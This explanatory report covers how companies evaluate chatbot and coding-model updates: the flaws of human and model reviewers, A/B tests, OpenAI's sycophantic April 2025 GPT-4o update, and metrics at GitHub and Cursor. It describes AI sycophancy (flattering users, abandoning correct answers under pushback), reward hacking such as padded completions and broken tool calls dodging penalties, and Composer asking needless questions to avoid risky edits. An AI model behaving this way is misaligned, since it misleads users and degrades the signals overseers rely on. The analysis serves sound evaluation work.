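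Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on each kind of answer, using conversations from two public collections, for a total of four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models that learned from complaints did better in three of the four. On WildBench, where requests are longer and harder, they did worse in all four, by 4 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Their method of finding complaints may also have added some of the noise. When checked against their own labels for whole conversations, the automatic detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

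Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the complaints are useful and the judges are at fault. They started with answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant one error at a time, for example by reversing cause and effect or swapping one software library for another. In one case the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so that it deleted every user. They then had a larger and a smaller model revise each flawed answer, once with a comment explaining how to fix it and once without. A model judge that was told about the planted error checked whether each revision had removed it. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

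A second judge saw only the prompt and the two revisions, and picked the better revision or declared a tie. The last column below covers the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, so the judge should have picked that revision every time.

| Source of the error and model revising it | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
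| Planted, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaint, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the smaller model's rates on planted errors as 49% and 81%, which does not change the conclusion. Across all the planted errors, the judge preferred the larger model's revisions without feedback by 38% to 27%, with the rest tied. More of those revisions still contained the error, so a company that relied on this judge would have rejected the better system.

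Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge misses errors that it could not have fixed itself. This has some support, since the larger model, when acting as the judge, was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on errors it could fix only with help. But the paper's appendix suggests a simpler explanation for much of the failure. When the judge compared an original answer with the same answer plus a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could evidently detect most of these errors when nothing else differed, but missed them when the two answers also differed in layout, tone and length. The researchers also found that revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style.

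### What would settle the dispute

The results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Liu and colleagues compared using a complaint with getting a new answer from a stronger model, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared it with revising the flawed answer. A new answer may avoid the error, so a complaint can help someone revise an answer and still be less useful than writing a new one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed complaints that expressed a personal preference, such as a request for a pasta recipe to be vegan, and kept 48%. If about half of all complaints apply only to the person who made them, Liu and colleagues have good reason to call the raw signal noisy.

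The reply is strong on planted errors but much weaker on real ones. For planted errors, the judge that checked the fixes agreed closely with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (on the same scale as alpha). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure depends on a checker that often disagreed with people about what had been fixed. The test is also partly circular, because the checker judged whether a revision had addressed the complaint, and one of the two models had been given that complaint. Addressing a user's complaint can also make an answer worse if the user was mistaken.

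Experts could settle much of this by comparing two answers to each real question, one written with the complaint and one from scratch, without knowing which was which. They would need unlimited time and a way to check facts. About 200 comparisons would be enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference with 80% power. If experts preferred the answers that used the complaint and the model judge did not, the judge would be at fault. If experts also preferred the answers written from scratch, Liu and colleagues would be right that the complaint adds little.

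That would still leave open the effect of training on complaints, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test. The losses on WildBench were measured with GPT-4's grades, so experts could regrade a sample of the same models' outputs. If the experts found no loss, the fault would lie in GPT-4's grading. If they found the same loss, training on complaints would have made the models worse at hard tasks, even if the complaints were useful for repairing single answers.

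### Measuring sycophancy without asking people

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed studies that measure sycophancy and found that none measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. The five main methods were giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", inserting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false statement, and asking another model to label the response. The same objection applies to many of the automatic tests that companies might use in place of reviewers. Batzner and colleagues recommend asking people, or else using a narrower term such as "agreeableness bias".

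They slightly overstate the lack of human evaluation. They say that only one study in their sample used crowdworkers to evaluate responses, but the paper by Sharma and colleagues, which is also in their sample, did too. Their main criticism still holds, because Sharma's crowdworkers were asked which reply they preferred, not whether either seemed sycophantic.

The criticism is strongest when a model adapts to the user. If a chatbot gives a housing lawyer a more technical answer than it gives a tenant, a test based on user descriptions could count ordinary personalisation as sycophancy. The criticism matters less when there is a right answer. If the chatbot correctly tells the tenant that her landlord must return the deposit, then reverses itself when she asks whether it is sure, the second answer is wrong regardless of its tone.

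Users' own reports are not enough to detect sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic model higher on trust and quality, which they would probably not have done if they had felt manipulated. It would be better for independent reviewers to compare two versions of the conversation, with the user's side of the dispute changed in one, and judge whether the difference in advice was justified.

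### Giving reviewers time and tools

The simplest remedy is to let reviewers look things up and take as long as they need. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had no internet access and Wen and colleagues' reviewers had a time limit, so both groups probably did worse than they would have without these restrictions. But neither team varied the time or the tools, so their results don't show how much either would help.

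More effort of the same kind may do little to reduce reviewers' mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that reviewers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. The trained model's programs could pass the simple tests that people tend to write. The benchmark's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, would have exposed the errors immediately. For the tenant's question, the equivalent is to give the reviewer the relevant statute and a list of points that a correct answer must contain.

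Adding reviewers helps only if each one is right more than half the time. Suppose five people judge an answer independently and the majority decides. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each is right only 41.5% of the time, as in Wen and colleagues' worst setting, the majority is right about 34% of the time, which is less accurate than a single reviewer and costs the company five times as much.

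### Testing reviewers with known answers

When a company tests its reviewers with answers of known quality, an easy test can show that they are paying attention but not that they can spot factual errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers more than 97% of the time gave the lower rating to a response that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers recruited in much the same way later missed many factual errors.

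Planted errors are a better test, because the company can make them as subtle as the ones it worries about. For example, it can take a correct answer about deposits, change the deadline or reverse who has to prove the damage, and count how often reviewers notice. Someone must first check that the planted errors are really errors. When people checked a sample of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' altered answers, 92% of those to technical prompts were actually wrong, but only 59% of those to creative writing prompts were, since an altered poem may be just as good as the original.

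With the detection rate, the company can correct its results. Let e be the true share of wrong answers, d the share of wrong answers that reviewers flag, and f the share of correct answers that they flag by mistake. Then

share flagged = e × d + (1 − e) × f

and so

e = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose reviewers flag 14% of the old version's answers and 13% of the new version's, which looks like a small improvement. In a test with planted errors, they catch 70% of mistakes in the old version's style but only 52% in the new version's, about the same drop as Wen and colleagues found for programs. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct answers from either version, the true error rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 14%, for the old version and (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.52 − 0.05), or about 17%, for the new one. The new version makes more errors, but reviewers flag fewer of its answers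 because they miss more of those errors.

The correction works only if the company measures detection separately for each version, using many errors planted in that version's own answers. With 100 planted errors, a detection rate of 52% has a 95% interval from about 42% to 62%, so the new version's error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 22%. Uncertainty in the other figures widens that range further.

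The way the company presents planted errors also affects how many are caught. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge almost never missed a planted error when the rest of the answer was identical, but often missed one when comparing two separately revised answers. A company that used only pairs that were otherwise identical would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should plant the error in one of two independently written answers, as in a real comparison.

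Even well-hidden planted errors may differ from the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested their own models with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance, though it had been almost perfect at finding bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Planted errors therefore show only whether reviewers can catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To learn about other kinds, experts have to check some ordinary answers from each version in full.

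### Calibrating model judges against experts

A model judge can review far more answers than a panel of lawyers, so companies will use one even though it makes mistakes. To calibrate the judge, the company has experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. It then measures how often the judge passes answers the experts reject, and how often it rejects answers they pass. These two rates are more useful than overall agreement, which can be high just because most answers are acceptable.

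The experts' sample has to come from the conversations in which the company will use the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' checker would have looked excellent if tested only on planted errors, but poor if tested on real complaints.

The company can also choose a better judge. When the smaller model in that study judged its own revisions, it picked the only corrected answer 68% of the time, compared with 81% for a much stronger judge. A developer whose newest model is also the best available has no stronger judge to use, and the judge it does use will probably share some of the model's blind spots. Better instructions help a little. Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model, then used it to choose among replies written to be sycophantic. It chose truthful replies somewhat more often than the unmodified reward model did, but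 much less often than a judge that always recognised the truth would have.

A judge's calibration also goes out of date when the model it evaluates is updated, because the new version may make errors that the judge is more likely to accept. Wen and colleagues' human reviewers likewise became worse at judging the same task after the model changed. Experts therefore need to check a new random sample of all the judge's verdicts for each candidate version. If they check only the cases where the judge was unsure or disagreed with a human reviewer, they will miss the wrong answers that both confidently accepted.

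## Reading live experiments and deciding on release

After a new version passes human review, a company usually tries it on a small share of users in an A/B test. Because the company assigns users at random, the groups differ only in the version they get and by chance. If 21% of users return the next day on the new version and 20% do on the old one, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the new version caused the difference.

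The test does not show why people came back. It also compares the new version only with the one already in use, so if the old version flatters people, an equally flattering replacement will look no worse. It usually ends within weeks, so it can miss effects that take longer to appear. As in a human review, averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). That is equivalent to 560,000 people, but a test with 10,000 users per version would include about seven in each group. If those seven came back every day, they would count as satisfied users in the return rate.

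### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial long enough to distinguish wanting to use a chatbot from benefiting from it. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions of a chatbot and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by different amounts. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and avoided any relationship.

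| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
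| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. A company that tested the versions for one day would have seen the warm ones lead by nearly three times as much as they did after a month. A month-long test of the same ratings would have given a better estimate but the same winner. The gap shrank by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate it would have taken about 11 more sessions to disappear.

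A longer test would therefore not have been enough. People who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship, yet their health was no better. The interval for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Participants assigned to discuss personal matters instead of politics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these conversations replaced something more useful and did no direct harm.

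The study provides weaker evidence about whether people wanted to use the chatbot than about whether it benefited them. The researchers scheduled the sessions, so they could not measure whether people would have come back by choice. They relied on reported sadness, which rose mainly in the final week as participants were about to lose access, and on stated intentions. When offered extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, about 44% of participants took it, but the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on average.

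Appeal and attachment both peaked when warmth was set to half the maximum strength the researchers used. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28 of the maximum. A company that adjusted warmth in small steps and kept each change that users found more engaging would probably move towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

Researchers can also measure a product's benefit by taking it away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users knew less about the news afterwards, but they also reported higher well-being and went on to use Facebook less, so their earlier use had been a poor guide to how they would feel without it.

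### Choosing metrics and a comparison group

Random assignment in an A/B test makes the comparison fair for any outcome, not only clicks. A company can draw conversations at random from both groups and have housing lawyers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. It can also ask tenants three months later whether they got their deposits back, as long as it tries to reach those who don't reply. Either would be a better main metric than thumbs-up clicks.

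Usage data is still useful for guardrail metrics such as response time, complaints or the share of users who abandon a task. But the small losses that guardrails permit can add up over many updates. Suppose each update may lower the share of correct answers by up to 1% of its current value. Twelve monthly updates could each pass and together lower it by about 11%, since 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. No single A/B test would show this, because each compares one month's version only with the previous month's.

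To measure the combined effect of a year's updates, the company could leave a random 1% of users on January's version until December and then compare them with a random sample of users assigned to receive every update. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to either group, even those who have since left. Otherwise, it would cover only people who were willing to keep using the version they were given.

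To maintain such a group, the company must pay to keep an old model running and must withhold real improvements from the people who use it. Withholding safety fixes would be hard to justify, so the company would have to apply them to both groups and accept a less clean comparison.

### Accepted code and retained code

GitHub changed how it judges Copilot's code completions, which finish the line or block that a programmer is typing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters programmers accept and leave in their code.

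| Invented numbers, per 1,000 suggestions | Accepted | Average length | Share of text kept | Characters retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mostly closes brackets | 400 | 5 characters | 90% | 1,800 |
| Model that writes whole lines | 250 | 40 characters | 70% | 7,000 |

The second model saves the programmer much more typing, but a company that looked only at acceptance rates would choose the first.

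A different weakness of counting characters is that it rewards length. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's model produced overlong completions with too many comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores). GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It does not say that retained characters were part of the reward, so the new metric may not have caused the padding. But the metric could easily have failed to reveal it, since a harmless comment takes one keystroke to accept and some effort to delete.

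GitHub reports that its newer completions model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If both are relative changes and the model showed as many suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion contributed about 7% more retained text (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07). Most of the gain would then come from programmers accepting more suggestions, which is some reassurance that it did not come from padding suggestions with extra text.

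Before running an A/B test on a completions model, GitHub checks whether the code the model writes builds and passes tests. A model judge then scores quality, relevance and helpfulness, partly because working code is not always what developers want. Next, internal developers compare models side by side in their own work, and specialists in particular programming languages check the results. GitHub releases a model only if its improvements in the A/B test are statistically significant.

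### When fewer suggestions are better

Copilot's next edit suggestions run on a different model. GitHub tests candidates for this model on fixed cases, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, then on a small percentage of live requests. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and rejected all of them as too weak to replace the version released in May. A later candidate passed and became the November release.

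GitHub reports how each release changed the rates at which Copilot showed suggestions and programmers accepted or hid them. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, on the assumption that every change is relative and that GitHub counts acceptances and hides per suggestion shown.

| Release | Shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
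| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% | −2.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% | −35.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% | −43.8% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, yet programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). A model can raise its acceptance rate just by withholding the suggestions programmers are least likely to accept, so the rate is a poor way to compare versions that show different numbers of suggestions.

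Whether the November version is worse depends on how disruptive an unwanted suggestion is. If programmers had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, with the new version they would see 755 and accept about 287. They would lose 13 or 14 useful suggestions and avoid about 232 unwanted ones, or roughly 17 for each useful one lost. Most programmers would probably prefer the new version, since an unwanted suggestion breaks their concentration and a missing one only means typing the edit themselves. Not everyone would, since some of GitHub's users wanted the model to step in immediately and continuously.

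The loss would also matter less if programmers used to accept the missing suggestions and then undo them. GitHub could check this by reporting retained characters for this feature, as it does for completions, or by measuring how long programmers take to finish a task.

Testing many candidates makes it likely that one will win by luck. If thirty candidates were all exactly as good as the current version, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%. GitHub does not say how many of its candidates reached an A/B test, though luck is an unlikely explanation for changes as large as November's. Still, when a company tests many candidates, the winner's measured gain tends to be larger than its true gain, so the company should repeat the winner's test on new users before relying on the size of the gain.

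### OpenAI's April 2025 update

For GitHub's November release, the live results agreed with the company's judgement. OpenAI faced a harder decision in April 2025, when users in an A/B test liked an update to GPT-4o but some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about it.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward had probably added to the problem. Testing each change separately could not have revealed their combined effect.

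The finished model did well on most of the company's checks. Its scores on fixed sets of test prompts were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so a chatbot that flatters ordinary people would pass them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI also A/B tested several candidates on live users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

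Experienced staff also talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, although its written rules for the model discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. The difference matters because managers can do little about a vague unease until someone names a fault they can test for.

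OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to withhold an update with good test results. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the mistake understandable. A company like OpenAI checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers whose main skill is raising measured scores tend to trust those scores over a gut feeling. Testers also often find models slightly odd, and it can be hard to tell whether anything is wrong.

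The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

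Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a model from late March that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. An A/B test comparing April's candidate with March's model could at best show how much worse the sycophancy had become since March. A comparison group still using February's model would have shown the effect of both updates.

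The A/B test may have correctly measured how much the average user liked the model, since the public complaints came from the most vocal users. Lambert raises the possibility that the model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The case against the update is that flattery can harm people who enjoy it, so their enjoyment doesn't show that the update was harmless.

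OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Kirk and colleagues' results suggest this would help only partly, since their participants still found the warm versions more engaging after four weeks.

In the fuller account a few days later, OpenAI made more specific promises. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or a change in personality, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It would also explain even subtle updates to users and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

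### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI added a sycophancy test. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that answers most questions. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

The live figures are better evidence than the test. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and the card does not specify whether the test used the same grader. If it did, the model could have learned to score well without becoming equally candid. The live figures come from ordinary conversations, but they also depend on how OpenAI identified sycophancy.

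The company later extended its tests to related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the August 2025 model with an October update, introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that outside studies have also found later models safer than GPT-4o.

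It is less clear whether warnings now stop releases. In August 2026 OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of ChatGPT's models, although it had done significantly worse than the previous version on one safety test. The test simulates long conversations with users who try to draw the model into harmful answers about self-harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of responses that violated the company's policies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous version to 9.9% for the new one. OpenAI went ahead because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments.

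Several facts suggest this decision was sound. The test consists of deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. Versions released in May had scored 84% and 85%, so the new model was worse than June's but better than those. It also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts than the model it replaced, so a delay would have kept users on a model more prone to these errors. The live evidence was a count of unsafe responses, which is much more relevant than thumbs-up clicks.

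But a live experiment has to be very large to find a rare harm. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an unsafe response about self-harm, OpenAI would have to check about 78,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold increase. It does not report how many it checked. OpenAI made a similar argument in May in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), where a fall in the emotional reliance score was too small to be statistically significant and the live experiment showed no increase in harm. In both documents, OpenAI promises to investigate why the simulated and live tests disagree, but the August one does not report what the company had found since May.

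August's document has a section on emotional reliance and self-harm but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers cannot compare scores across releases. Sycophancy is still a problem. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model for users on its free and cheapest plans to cut excessively flattering language, as Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company, alleging that it concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it.

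Commercial pressure works against the new rules. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Lambert had written in May that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not even considering retention. Both accounts could be true, since the people who train a model and those who decide whether to release it may have different goals.

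### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

An earlier case at Facebook suggests that quantifying testers' doubts, one proposed response to the GPT-4o episode, may not be enough to give them more weight. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments whose results Facebook's engineers and data scientists had posted on the company's internal network.

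Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be judged bad. A team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and show them less prominently. This reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary that the New York Times reviewed said "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

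The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in users' feeds, but the number of sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no authority over such decisions.

The summary is good evidence of why the team changed its approach, although Roose and colleagues do not report how large either effect was. Users' survey answers could also reflect their politics, so more demotion would not necessarily have been better. But the team used sessions as a guardrail metric, and because of it weakened a change that Facebook's own surveys supported. Bing had adopted sessions per user to protect users from bad search results, whereas Facebook used a very similar measure in a way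 that protected engagement. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that people are always worse off when they open Facebook less.

### How much a warning should count

A company can estimate how seriously to take a tester's warning by combining it with A/B test results. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of its updates are bad, that its A/B tests favour 90% of good updates and 70% of bad ones (because users like some of the faults), and that its testers flag 10% of good updates and 60% of bad ones.

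| Out of 1,000 updates | Good | Bad | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Favoured by the A/B test | 810 | 70 | 8% |
| Favoured by the A/B test and flagged | 81 | 42 | 34% |
| Favoured by the A/B test and not flagged | 729 | 28 | 4% |

The favourable A/B test provides little reassurance, because most bad updates pass it too. Passing lowers the chance that an update is bad only from 10% to 8%. If a tester then flags the update, that chance rises to 34%, so about two-thirds of such updates are still good.

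The calculation assumes independence, meaning that testers are equally likely to flag a bad update whether or not it wins the A/B test, and likewise for a good update. This assumption may be wrong in either direction. Bad updates that please users may have subtle faults that testers also miss. If testers flagged only 30% of those updates, a flag would mean a 21% chance that the update is bad. But testers may be especially alert to flattery, a fault that improves A/B test results. If they flagged 80%, the chance would be 41%.

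The right decision also depends on costs. Let L be the loss from releasing a bad update and D the loss from holding back a good one. With the original rates, holding back a flagged update is right when

0.34 × L > 0.66 × D

which means when L is more than about 1.9 times D. Without a flag, L would have to be about 26 times D. A company that puts the ratio anywhere between those figures should release updates that nobody flags and hold back those that someone does. For a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for personal advice, a ratio above two seems easy to defend, unless the update contains something users urgently need.

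The company can delay a flagged update, rather than abandon it, while someone tests for the fault that the testers suspect. If a targeted test caught 90% of bad updates and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, then among the 123 flagged updates the company would stop 38 of the 42 bad ones and reject four of the 81 good ones. The other 77 good updates would reach users a little late. This would have been feasible in April 2025, because Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023 and everything in the update could have waited a week.

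### Veto, score or written reasons

Letting reviewers veto a release prevents a company from disregarding their warnings when the metrics are favourable. The objection is that a veto puts a small group's taste ahead of the preferences of everyone who uses the product. Some people want a warmer chatbot than the testers do, and they may have good reasons. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. Lambert adds that many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so their experience differs from the average user's.

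A veto also gives testers a reason to flag anything unfamiliar, because they will be blamed for a bad update they let through, while few people will notice a good one they blocked. If they began to flag 40% of good updates and 80% of bad ones, only 15% of the flagged updates that the A/B test favoured would be bad, and the company would be holding back nearly six good updates for each bad one. It might also block an update that made the chatbot more accurate, because the answers no longer felt friendly.

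A weighted score can leave reviewers with no influence, even though it seems more balanced. Suppose a company gives the A/B test 50% of the weight, fixed tests 30% and reviewers 20%, scores each from −1 to +1 and releases anything above zero. If the A/B test and fixed tests are fully positive, the total is at least 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the company will release the update however strongly the reviewers object. The weights should depend on how well each check separates good updates from bad ones. With the assumed rates, a favourable A/B test multiplies the odds that an update is bad by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.8, whereas a flag multiplies them by 0.60/0.10, or 6.

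The company could instead let managers overrule reviewers but require them to write down why before the release. This takes little effort and leaves a record for auditors to check. It can become a formality, though, because a manager who wants to release an update can always write that users liked it. The company should therefore require evidence about the specific fault the reviewers suspect, and that evidence should come from something other than the signal that trained the model. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers could have cited users' reactions and general test scores, but they had no results on sycophancy.

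A temporary veto is probably the best arrangement. A reviewer who names a suspected fault can delay the release until someone has tested for it. If testing doesn't reveal the fault, managers may release the update and record their reasons. If reviewers can only say that something feels wrong, they get a fixed period, perhaps a week, to find examples. For grave harms such as encouraging suicide, the veto should last until the company has evidence that the model is safe. Whoever makes the final decision should not be responsible for meeting a target for daily users.

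The company should also record which warnings turn out to be right, so that it can replace assumed rates with measured ones. Relying only on problems seen after release would bias those rates, because nobody learns whether a blocked update would have harmed anyone. The company can instead run the same targeted tests on every flagged update and on a random sample of the others.

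## Monitoring systems that are retrained continuously

A temporary veto is workable when a company releases a new version every few weeks, but Cursor can replace its coding model several times a day, too often for people to review each version. Detecting a 55 to 45 preference takes 780 side-by-side comparisons, or 130 hours at ten minutes each. Finishing in five hours would require 26 reviewers working without a break, and more to take over at night. Five hours is also too short for an A/B test to show whether users come back the next day. Most versions will therefore reach users after automatic tests alone, and a loss in quality too small for those tests to detect can repeat many times before a person reviews the model.

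### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first used this method to train its autocomplete model, Tab, which it says handles over 400 million requests a day. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company had extended the method to Composer, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

Each of Cursor's retraining cycles starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the model's weights, and runs automatic tests on the new checkpoint. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys it to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours.

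These systems are retrained quickly because training works best on responses to the model's own latest output. If training falls behind, users are responding to an outdated version, and Jackson and colleagues say this makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The main automatic test is CursorBench. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, says the test's tasks come from the company's own engineers. They are harder and vaguer than those in most public tests, with a median of 181 changed lines of code and only 390 characters per request. Separate tests cover code quality, ambiguous requests, interruptions and "eager editing", where the model changes code although the user only asked a question. These are sensible things to test, but the engineers' tasks are unlikely to resemble those of a beginner building a first website.

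In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not disclose how many users took part, how long the test ran, how uncertain the figures are, or whether persistent edits and dissatisfied messages were part of the reward. If they were, the test shows that training improved the measures it optimized. Faster replies may also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

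### Two faults in the reward

Composer sometimes issued a broken tool call, and Cursor originally discarded those records. Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task that the model completes 30% of the time, a valid attempt earns on average

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call earned zero reward, which was better than the −0.4 expected from attempting a hard task. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so broken calls probably became more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which gives them a reward of −1. That is worse than the expected reward for any attempt with some chance of success.

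The other fault was harder to see because it involved a behaviour Cursor wanted. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a bad edit lowered the reward but a clarifying question did not. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A good programmer also does this when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, Composer was never penalised for asking too many questions. Jackson and colleagues report that, left unchecked, the rate of editing falls steeply. They caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

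Cursor's published metrics could have improved while this happened. In the invented example below, users keep 90% of edits on 800 easy requests and 50% on 200 risky ones.

| Invented numbers, per 1,000 requests | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model edits every time | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| Model asks a question on risky requests | 800 | 720 | 90% |

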